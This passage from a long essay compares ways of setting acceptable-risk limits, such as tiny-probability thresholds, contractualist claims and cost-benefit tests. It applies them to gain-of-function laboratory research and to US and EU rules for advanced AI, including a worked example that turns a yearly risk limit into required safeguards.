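Monton revived this proposal in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). It deals with the magical stranger, who could otherwise keep raising his promise until it outweighed any doubt about him. According to Kosonen, Monton thinks people may choose their own thresholds within reason, and sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. At that level the St Petersburg game is worth $50. His threshold is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's, so two people who accept the principle can still disagree about almost every real risk.

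Defenders of expected value often appeal to the long run, in which average results tend to approach the expected value. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that a single choice should be guided by the whole series of choices it belongs to, and that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value throughout the series. This is a good reason to wear a seat belt, but it is weaker for a chance of one in a quadrillion, because nobody will ever make enough such choices for the average to get close to the expected value. It is also weaker when the risk is extinction, because humanity can't recover and try again.

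Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate a drawback of ignoring probabilities below a threshold. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, however, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day. A threshold would prevent this, but she would have to refuse a trade that seems worth making.

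If she uses Buffon's threshold, she stops after 9,205 trades. The next trade would lower her chance from just above 1 in 10,000 to just below it, and no prize could persuade her to accept. Beckstead and Thomas call this *timid* and continuing to trade *reckless*. They show that the only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Phasing in the discount gradually doesn't remove the problem, because at some point the weight still drops to zero and no prize can make up for it. But recklessness is also hard to accept. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* explains that a consistent fanatic should spend all their time chasing tiny chances of infinite value, since nobody can be completely sure that such chances don't exist.

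Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can also lead people to choose a plainly worse option. Kosonen cites Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson's *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) among the works that discuss this. In the simplest case, someone has a negligible chance of saving a life and would give up nothing by trying, yet the rule treats trying as no better than doing nothing. Using small probabilities to break ties solves that case but not harder ones. Kosonen imagines two equally expensive space programmes that might extend humanity's remaining billion years. She sets the threshold just above 2%, which is unrealistically high, to keep the numbers simple.

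| Programme | Chance of 2 billion years | Chance of 5 billion years | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2% | 1 billion |
| B | 4% | 1% | 1 billion |

The programmes differ only in one event with a 1% chance, in which A gives humanity five billion years and B gives it two. A is therefore never worse than B and might be much better. But the rule ignores both chances of five billion years and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one:

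A: (0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.03 billion years

B: (0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.04 billion years

So it recommends B.

A more practical drawback for a regulator is that people who ignore improbable events stop caring whether a small risk becomes much smaller, as Barrington (2022) describes in *Deontological decision theory*. An official who ignored risks below one in a million would have no reason to prefer a collider with a 2 in 100 billion chance of destroying the Earth to one with a 2 in 100 million chance.

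More sophisticated rules avoid some of these problems. Tail Discounting, which Kosonen examines, ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at both ends. Dividing an outcome more finely makes no difference, because the order stays the same. But the rule might not ignore extinction, however improbable it is. A future full of suffering could be worse than extinction soon, and if both worse and better futures are likely enough, extinction falls in the middle of the ranking and counts in full. Cibinel (2023) argues more generally that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either back to fanatical choices or to circular preferences, and that varying the threshold with the context doesn't help. Critics of fanaticism may still be right that something is wrong with paying the stranger, but they don't yet have a rule that a regulator could safely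 adopt.

### Which probability a mandate depends on

People who call precautions against catastrophe fanatical often mix up the probability of the catastrophe, how much a whole policy would lower it, and how much one person's contribution would lower it. Kosonen gives cautious figures for all three in the case of AI. The figures differ so much that whether each is small enough to ignore depends on whose threshold is used.

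| Quantity | Size | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe within a century | 1 in 1,000 | counts | counts | counts |
| Reduction from a $1 billion programme | 1 in 100,000 | ignored | counts | counts |
| Reduction from a $10,000 donation | 1 in 10 billion | ignored | ignored | counts |

The donor's problem is real, but governments don't share it. A mandate binds every company it covers, so its benefit is the total reduction in risk it achieves, after allowing for evasion and for how other countries respond. A company can't excuse itself by showing that its own compliance would hardly change the risk, just as a driver can't justify a lifetime without a seat belt by citing the small risk of a single mile. The probability of the catastrophe still matters, because it limits how much risk a rule can remove,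 and a legal risk limit applies to it directly.

An exemption for negligible risks would have to be based on the combined risk from all the companies over a long period. If Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI per century were split equally among ten companies, each company's risk per month would be only about 1 in 120,000, which Buffon would have ignored.

Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 if their assumption about its effect is right, which is above even Buffon's threshold. Some policies do have tiny effects. On Kosonen's figures, spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres across would lower the risk of extinction over the next century by about 1 in 300 billion. But a government could reject this search without using a threshold, because with 8 billion people alive, it would prevent about 0.027 expected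 deaths, at a cost of about $45 billion per death prevented.

An ordinary cost-benefit test rules out fanaticism as long as it counts only people who are alive now, because that limits the stakes. At $14.2 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $4.7 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving them all is worth less than $5. If Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future people is right, the same chance of saving all of those people is worth a billion lives in expectation. A government that counted them in full would have to decide whether some probabilities are too small to act on.

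## Consent, fairness and the claims of each person

A seat belt mostly protects the person who wears it, so a driver can object that a law requiring one treats her like a child. John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this objection in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may coerce an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for the adult's own good, which would be *paternalistic*. HSE's explanation that society regulates voluntary risks when they affect enough people doesn't answer Mill, because his objection applies no matter how many drivers endanger only themselves.

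Defenders of the law have better replies. In a crash, an unbelted passenger can hit and injure other people in the car, and taxpayers often help pay for the injuries. Many drivers also want to wear a belt but don't always bother, and they may welcome a fine that makes them do it. In the 1978 experiment, 78% of the people who read about lifetime risks favoured compulsory belts or air bags. About the best a legislator can tell the other 22% is that the burden is very small.

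Defending a rule on a pathogen laboratory or an AI company doesn't require these replies, because the rule mainly protects people other than those it restrains. Someone who strongly opposes seat belt laws can consistently support such a rule. Employees may accept the danger to themselves when they take the job, but they can't accept it for everyone else.

Actual consent can't be the test either. Almost every activity puts some stranger at slight risk, and if everyone exposed had a veto, one refusal would end air travel. The usual substitute is a vote in a legislature, but this is a poor one for a worldwide hazard, since the US Congress represents only about 4% of the people an American AI company might kill.

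### Starr's thousandfold difference

Chauncey Starr, the engineer who proposed an upper bound on reactor risk, tried to measure how much consent affects the risks people accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he concluded that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) describes how Starr compared the voluntary and involuntary risks that society accepts. He assumed that accident records reveal which risks a society has accepted, and that these preferences last long enough to guide later decisions. He then plotted the risk of death from activities against their estimated benefit per person, and drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. The curves were about a factor of 1,000 apart. On both, the accepted risk seemed to rise with the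 cube of the benefit.

When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to the same data, this pattern disappeared. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. With the other three, the accepted risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. The two curves therefore cross, and the ratio between them varies with the benefit. If voluntary risks are 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones at one level of benefit, the two are equal at about five times that benefit.

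Even the positions of Starr's data points were uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen showed that the industry's output suggested a value of at most about $100. Accident records also measure deaths rather than how dangerous people thought an activity was. And some imposed risks may be low because regulators forced companies to reduce them, in which case it would be circular to use the records to decide what regulators should require.

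The other three involuntary activities were commercial aviation, electric power and motor vehicles. Driving was already on the involuntary curve, so it is a mistake to divide its risk by 1,000 to find an acceptable level for AI.

Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control matter to people, and noted that Starr had properly qualified his results. The study gives some support to a stricter standard for imposed risks, but not to any particular number. HSE's limit for the public is only ten times stricter than its limit for workers.

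### Claims before the event

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, replaces actual consent with a test of what people could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that an action is right on this theory only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for personal reasons. The total benefit to everyone doesn't count as a personal reason.

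Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates the appeal of comparing claims person by person with a driverless train that is about to kill an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but this will make all the passengers late. Most people think she should stop it however many passengers there are. Yet if the man's life is worth $14.2 million and each delay costs $10, a cost-benefit test favours letting the train kill him once there are more than 1.42 million passengers. Contractualists object that nobody suffers the sum of those delays, since each passenger would lose only a few minutes while the man would lose his life.

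In the *ex ante* (before-the-event) form of the theory, the strength of a person's claim when outcomes are uncertain is the harm multiplied by its probability. A person's claim against a risk of death therefore depends on their individual risk *p*, however many other people share it. Regulators then have to compare that claim with the claims of the people a precaution would burden.

Suppose that an average person who died would lose 40 years of life, or about 350,000 hours. A one-in-a-million risk of death is then an expected loss of 0.35 hours, or 21 minutes, for each person. If everyone could remove this risk by giving up five minutes, each person would have an expected net gain of 16 minutes. Nobody could reasonably reject the precaution, and it would also pass a cost-benefit test.

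Now suppose the only way to remove the same risk is to close a field of research, which would be as bad for each of its 1,000 researchers as losing five years of life. A cost-benefit analyst would close the field, because 8 billion people would gain 320,000 years in total and the researchers would lose the equivalent of 5,000. But each researcher's claim is 125,000 times as strong as anyone's claim to be spared the risk, so the closure is wrong on the contractualist view.

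Compensation would change that verdict. If 8 billion people shared the researchers' loss equally, each would give up about 20 seconds to gain 21 minutes. A government could close the field and pay the researchers, if money can make up for a lost career. A regulator might also give their claim less weight, since part of their loss would be the freedom to endanger other people.

The theory can also require a precaution that cost-benefit analysis rejects. Suppose a factory exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a 1% chance of death, and removing the danger would add $10 to the bills of 100 million customers. The precaution would cost $1 billion and prevent ten expected deaths, worth $142 million, so it fails the cost-benefit test. But at the same rate, each neighbour's 1% risk is worth $142,000, while each customer would lose only $10, so each neighbour has a stronger claim than any customer.

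A global catastrophe doesn't have this pattern, because everyone is at risk and no small group has an especially strong claim. If the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is 1% per decade, each person has a serious claim to protection. If it is one in a million, each person's claim is worth only 21 minutes of life expectancy, even though the expected death toll is 8,000.

### Frick's three vaccines

The main defence of the before-the-event form is Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). Rüger sets out Frick's central example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

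| Vaccine | Result | Strongest claim against it before the event | Strongest claim after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | Paralysed leg | Paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently | 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 known children die | Certain death | Death |

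Frick chooses the second vaccine and defends the choice by considering one child at a time. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a girl named Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The first vaccine gives her 8, and the second gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for that child at the time.

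This argument is persuasive when applied to children, who can't decide for themselves. It is less persuasive when applied to adults, who may not want an official to act in their interest, so it doesn't answer the Millian objection to seat belt laws.

Scanlon originally favoured the rival *ex post* (after-the-event) form, which compares the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. With the second vaccine, some child will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg. This form therefore favours the first vaccine, which leaves a million children disabled. Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

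Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualists can avoid adding up harms. She argues that many of their principles add up harms under another name, and that the rest would forbid almost everything people do, because ordinary activities always put somebody at risk. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a similar dilemma, in which the after-the-event form of contractualism makes most public policy hard to justify, and it is unclear how the before-the-event form differs from cost-benefit analysis. The example of the researchers shows one difference, which appears when a heavy burden falls on a few people the regulator can identify.

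That difference depends on knowing who they are, and Rüger thinks this is a serious flaw. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weaker than the rest. You must let him either kill the hostage in the weak box or disfigure the other 25, which lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, under contractualism you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed if you let the villain kill. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62, compared with 9.52 if you let him disfigure the 25, so on Frick's view you should let Zeta die. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the boxes are opaque, and he recommends an amended after-the-event form of contractualism.

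The researchers' case has the same problem. If a government banned the field before anyone knew who would work in it, each of 8 billion people would have a 1 in 8 million chance of losing five years, an expected loss of about 20 seconds. The ban would then be justified without compensation, although it would be unjustified once the 1,000 researchers had been hired. This makes some sense, because people who have not yet trained for a career can choose another one. But the result also depends partly on the regulator not knowing who will be affected, and it's hard to see why that ignorance should make a policy fairer.

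### Curran on catastrophic risk

Curran argues that both forms give surprisingly little support to precautions against catastrophe. She is criticizing longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority, but her main example concerns people who are already alive. A philanthropist named Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would lower the risk of a fatal catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from one in a million to five in ten million, saving 50 lives in expectation.

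Before the event, each patient has a claim to be saved from almost certain death, and each citizen has a claim to have their risk reduced by one in two million. If Arthur compares these claims one at a time, he must treat the patients.

Some philosophers think many weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one, but only if each is close enough to it in strength. They would, for example, save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one person from death. Curran tests whether the citizens' claims are close enough by imagining Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. He should cross, even though he runs a tiny risk of being killed by a car. Curran reasons that if Harry may not put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's life, the citizens may not put theirs ahead of the patients' lives.

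Curran concludes that the after-the-event form does not support funding the research over treating the patients either. If the citizens faced independent risks, Arthur could expect about 50 more of them to die without the research, and he could defend funding it because 50 deaths are worse than ten. But in an AI catastrophe they would all die together, so if he treats the patients instead, almost certainly nobody will die as a result. Each of the 100 million possible complaints of death is discounted by 99.99995%, which Curran thinks leaves them too weak to compete with the patients' complaints.

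On Curran's reading of the after-the-event form, people's claims become weaker when many would die together. This reverses the usual view of large accidents, reflected in the Dutch limit line, which is stricter in such cases. Curran finds the result less strange than it first appears, because she thinks a choice should depend on what someone can reasonably expect to happen, not on a mathematical average.

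One way to avoid Curran's conclusion is to compare the severity of the harms first, so that one possible death can compete with another, and discount for probability only afterwards. Curran replies with the example of a flight path over an island with one inhabitant. The route would save many passengers time but expose the islander to a minute risk of a plane falling on him. If his possible death counts in full at the first stage, the passengers' convenience can't compete with it, so planes may never fly over the island, however small the risk.

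Her argument depends on how much a precaution lowers the risk, not on how large the risk was. She thinks the reductions are tiny because people can't reliably control the far future. That may not be true of a mandate that protects people alive now. Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, which is roughly the risk of five years on American roads. It isn't obvious that Harry must accept that risk for a stranger. If a mandate halved a 10% risk of extinction, each person's claim would be a 1 in 20 chance of being saved, and few people would say that Harry must cross the road at those odds. Philosophers who allow any adding up of claims could add together claims of that size.

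Arthur is also deciding whom to help, and he hasn't put anyone in danger. A company that builds a dangerous system does endanger people, and they may have stronger claims against it than against a philanthropist who fails to protect them. Curran doesn't treat the theory as settled. She thinks a plausible morality should require saving the man on the track and also permit spending on catastrophic risks, and she suspects no theory can consistently do both.

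### More precaution than cost-benefit analysis

In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018), the legal scholar Keating defends a stricter standard than cost-benefit analysis for people who impose serious risks on others. He points out that American law already contains two such standards. Under the *safe-level* standard, regulators must reduce a risk until it is no longer significant, whatever the cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 applies this standard to pesticide residues, requiring a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" and an extra margin for infants and children. Under the *feasibility* standard, which is common in workplace safety, they must reduce a significant risk as far as they can without destroying the activity that causes it.

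Suppose a filter would prevent deaths among a factory's workers at a cost of $50 million per death prevented. It would fail a cost-benefit test that values preventing a death at $14.2 million, but the feasibility standard would require it if the risk is significant and the industry can survive the expense.

Keating gives two reasons for going further than the cost-benefit test. First, the test treats society like one person deciding for herself, who may sensibly accept a harm in return for a larger benefit. But when an accident ruins one person's life and other people keep the profits, no single person has made that bargain. Second, he argues that harms matter more than benefits. Death, disability and disease take away the basic powers people need to run their own lives, and few benefits add as much to those powers.

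Critics such as Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner reply that no moral theory supports the feasibility standard. One practical objection is that the $50 million could prevent three or four deaths elsewhere. A defender can answer that the factory owes protection to the people it endangers, and that a company excused from buying the filter won't necessarily spend the money saving anyone else.

The two standards could lead to opposite rules for advanced AI. Under the feasibility standard, developers would have to take every precaution their industry could survive, but they could continue despite a 10% risk of extinction if nobody knew how to reduce it. The safe-level standard would stop them until they could make the risk insignificant. Keating's reasons seem to favour the stricter rule here, because the harm would be death for everyone, including the people who had hoped to benefit.

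### The people who would lose most from delay

People exposed to a dangerous technology may also gain from it, and Frick's argument can then support the company developing it. If AI would improve each person's prospects even after allowing for the risk, its developers can tell each person that they acted in that person's interest. Jones's finding that large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality makes this a serious possibility, but the gains and losses differ from person to person.

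Suppose that delaying AI for a year would remove a 1% risk of extinction. An average person with 40 years left would gain about five months of life expectancy. Now suppose a patient will die within the year unless she is cured. Without the delay, she would have a 10% chance of a cure that gives her 20 more years. The delay would therefore reduce her life expectancy by two years, and the extinction risk hardly matters to her because she has so little time left without the cure.

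The patient's claim against the delay is about five times as strong as the average person's claim for it, so the delay is wrong on the strict before-the-event view. A cost-benefit analyst would support it, because even if all 62 million people who die in a year had the same chance of a cure, they would lose 124 million years in total, while the world's 8 billion people would gain about 3.2 billion. The strict view would favour the delay only if it lowered the risk by more than 5 percentage points, because only then would the average person's claim exceed the patient's. Philosophers who allow some adding up of claims would probably also support the delay, since the average person's gain of five months is not trivial compared with the patient's loss of two years.

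Keating's distinction between harms and benefits doesn't settle this, because a cure would prevent the same harm as the mandate. But a disease would kill the patient, whereas a company would kill everyone else, so someone who thinks killing people is worse than letting them die has a reason to favour the delay even when the patient stands to lose more. A regulator could also weaken the patient's objection by restricting only the most dangerous systems and leaving specialised medical tools alone, unless the dangerous systems are the ones most likely to find the cure.

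## What rules for pathogen research and advanced AI require

A regulator who wants to restrict only the most dangerous work needs a way to identify it. For chemical plants and rocket launches, the test is partly numerical, such as a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 to a neighbour. American policy on dangerous pathogens and the main American and European laws on advanced AI depend mostly on what a virus or an AI model can do, and contain no such risk figure.

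### Expected deaths from a year of laboratory work

Some virologists alter bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, hoping to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2014 the US government stopped funding such experiments while it worked out a new policy. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) defended the pause with an estimate of how many deaths one laboratory might cause.

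One estimate of the expected deaths from pathogen research multiplies the rate of accidental infections in American high-containment laboratories (four recorded over about 2,044 laboratory-years) by the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic and by the number of deaths that would follow.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A worker is infected, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
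| The infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Share of 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

The paper gives the smallest death toll from such a pandemic as 2 million, but 1% of 24% of 7 billion is about 17 million. The figure should probably be 20 million, because only that number gives 2,000 expected deaths when multiplied by 0.01%. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary that repeats the 2 million figure.

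Dividing the expected deaths among 7 billion people gives an individual risk of between 1 in 3.5 million and 1 in 5,000 per laboratory-year. The lower figure is within the British regulator's "broadly acceptable" band, and the higher one is twice its limit for the public, so the per-person comparison doesn't settle whether the work is tolerable. A cost-benefit test is harder to pass. Even at the low end, about 90 of the 2,000 expected deaths would be American. If each is valued at $14.2 million, the experiments would have to produce about $1.3 billion in benefits per laboratory-year to justify the risk.

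Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the benefits were large. The same money could pay for other flu research, so they wanted to count only the benefits these experiments would offer beyond that research. Supporters hoped to use the results to spot dangerous strains in birds, but one mutation thought to signal danger had appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus without making it more severe or more transmissible.

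They also listed reasons why their figures might be too high or too low. Laboratories doing this work often take extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories with lower and higher containment, which understates the accident rate, and other countries may have weaker standards.

### Once in 33 billion years

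Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had done some of the best-known experiments, got a very different answer from the same records. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, pointed out in 2015 that none of the recorded infections involved a virus. He therefore put the risk of infection below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year, and reduced it further for each of his laboratory's precautions:

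- airtight cabinets and trained staff, by an assumed factor of 10
- vaccination, by 65%
- antiviral drugs after any exposure, by 80%

That left about one chance in 10 million per worker per year. He then estimated that an infected worker was 20,000 times less likely to start an outbreak than Lipsitch and Inglesby had assumed. This combined a factor of 100 for reduced shedding of the virus, another 100 for quarantine, and 2 for the virus being adapted to ferrets. With ten workers, he expected an infection to spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

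Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected that an absence of recorded infections does not show that the infection rate is tiny. By a standard statistical rule, recording no infections is compatible with any rate from zero up to three divided by the number of laboratory-years, which here is 3 ÷ 2,044, or about 0.15%. That is only slightly below their original 0.2%. They added that workers had caught infections in high-containment laboratories in several other countries, and that accidents usually go unreported.

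Multiplying the effects of the precautions also assumes that they fail independently. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure will get neither the drugs nor the quarantine. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the chance of an outbreak rises about fiftyfold, even if every other factor is correct. That is still a very small risk, but the bigger danger is that the whole calculation is wrong. Under Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, a 1 in 1,000 chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is right would put the risk at 1 in 10 million per year or more, over 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

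Fouchier's doubts about the death toll are harder to dismiss, because the 60% fatality rate comes from people ill enough to be tested for bird flu and so misses mild cases. He also argued that nature is far more likely than a laboratory to cause the next pandemic, since flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. That may be true, but the argument has the same flaw as the asteroid test for colliders, because a large natural risk doesn't excuse adding an avoidable one.

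In a later, more detailed assessment, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002 to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies the result by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016 to 0.8% a year. Multiplying by four assumes that foreign laboratories are as safe as American ones.

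### American policy in late 2026

The current policy doesn't use any of these estimates. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its earlier rules with a ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts. It applies only if the work could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes include recreating an extinct pathogen and building "mirror organisms", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life.

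The definition includes neither a probability nor a death toll. One example of a significant consequence is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, which is far short of a global catastrophe. For borderline projects, reviewers ask whether experts would expect an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and disregard outcomes that are possible but "highly unlikely". This wording seems to concern whether the experiment would make the agent more dangerous, not whether the agent would escape. If reviewers applied it to escapes, they might ignore the 1 in 10,000 chance behind Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate, even though it implies 2,000 expected deaths.

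Researchers must weigh the risks and benefits of any borderline project, and an independent federal board then reviews it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

Some scientists who want strict oversight are dissatisfied with the policy. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, Lipsitch thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, fears that it will discourage infectious disease research in general. Forty projects that the government halted in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them relate to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other experts said the restrictions could leave the country less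 prepared for outbreaks.

The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, which was also the deadline for federal agencies to issue detailed guidance. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The largest gap is private research, because the ban depends on federal funding and a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Stopping such work would require a new law, which the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described in November as something for a working group to explore. Purely computational design of new pathogens is also exempt unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

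In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing its guidelines on genetic engineering with a biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. The government has also introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

### Risk, capability and computing power

Rules for AI likewise focus on what a system can do. Koessler and colleagues explain why and suggest how a limit on risk could still be useful.

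The computing power used to train a model is the easiest quantity to regulate, and developers can predict it before training starts. But it is a crude guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use a *compute threshold* only to decide which models deserve closer attention. A *capability threshold* is more informative. It might, for example, require a company to add safeguards once its model can give useful help to someone making a biological weapon. Harm also depends, however, on how many people would try to make one and how well society could defend itself. Only a limit on the risk itself, which Koessler and colleagues call a *risk threshold*, takes all of this into account, and nobody can yet reliably make the estimates it requires.

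They therefore recommend first choosing a risk limit, then working out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and basing most decisions on tests for those capabilities. A company that skips the first step can easily set inconsistent thresholds, for example by tolerating far more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. It may also be too strict if it considers only whether a capability *could* cause a disaster and not how likely it is to.

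Under their proposal, a company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, or pay for outside tests, but it would not automatically have to stop.

In 2024, regulators used compute thresholds but not capability thresholds. An order by President Biden required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU had chosen a threshold of 10²⁵ for its own law. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California put the 10²⁶ threshold into a state law that September. California and the EU have since begun to require companies to define capability thresholds too, but neither has set a risk limit that those thresholds must meet.

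### From a yearly limit to a safeguard

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a regulator decides that biological attacks made possible by AI may add at most 1 in a million to the average person's yearly risk of death. For 8 billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths a year. If five developers share this limit equally, each may add at most 1,600 expected deaths a year.

Suppose also that a successful attack would kill 10 million people on average. Each developer may then add at most

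1,600 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.00016

successful attacks per year, or about one in 6,250 years.

The developer next needs a model of how misuse would lead to harm. Say that two groups a year would seriously attempt an attack using its system. Without AI, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the system would raise this to 1 in 1,000. The added risk is

2 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.0018,

which is about 11 times the allowance.

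The capability threshold follows from the same figures. Two groups can use up the allowance if the system raises each one's chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1.8 in 10,000, an increase of 0.00008. Nobody can measure that increase directly, so the developer would need a substitute, such as a trial of how much the system helps beginners with harmless laboratory tasks. Experts would then have to judge what trial result corresponds to an 80% increase in a terrorist group's chances.

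This system is far above the threshold, so its safeguards must remove at least 91% of the added risk. A filter that blocks 80% of it isn't enough. If the developer also checks customers' identities and turns away 60% of the malicious ones, 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the added risk remains, just under the 9% allowed. But a group that can fool the filter may also be good at faking an identity, so the two safeguards could fail together, like the precautions in Rotterdam. Publishing the model for anyone to download would break the limit, because users could remove the filter and skip the identity check.

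The share of risk a safeguard must remove depends heavily on the guesses. With 20 groups a year instead of two, it would have to remove 99.1%. Governments have intelligence about such groups, while companies know what their systems can do, so neither can complete the calculation alone. The estimate also depends on the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month limit would suit companies' planning, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, in which case the estimate would miss most of the harm.

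### What the AI laws require

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

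California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and drop the prohibition. The amended version takes effect in January 2027.

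| Text | Harm covered | Probability | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Significant, large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | No limit | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft |
| EU code of practice | The same, with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation named | Developers must estimate it, but may use words | Set capability tiers, justify what risk is acceptable, usually get outside evaluations |
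| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No limit; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same 50 people or $1 billion | No limit | Similar disclosure, with incidents reported within 72 hours |

California's figure of 50 people resembles the British criterion for industrial sites, but only the British regulator limits how often such accidents may happen. California requires a company to describe its capability thresholds and safeguards but doesn't specify how safe the result has to be. A company could apparently comply while openly accepting a large risk, as long as it described its approach honestly and followed it.

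The bar for harm is also so low that a system that might kill 60 people and one that might kill 8 billion both pose catastrophic risks under the law, and the state requires the same kind of document for both. A low bar is reasonable for a disclosure law because it reveals more hazards, but it would work badly for a ban, which could then cover a car factory's software.

The EU code comes closest to a risk limit. Developers that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and may release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. But each developer proposes its own standard of acceptability. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate choice to set that standard, because it involves judgements about the value of lives and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor.

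### What developers accept

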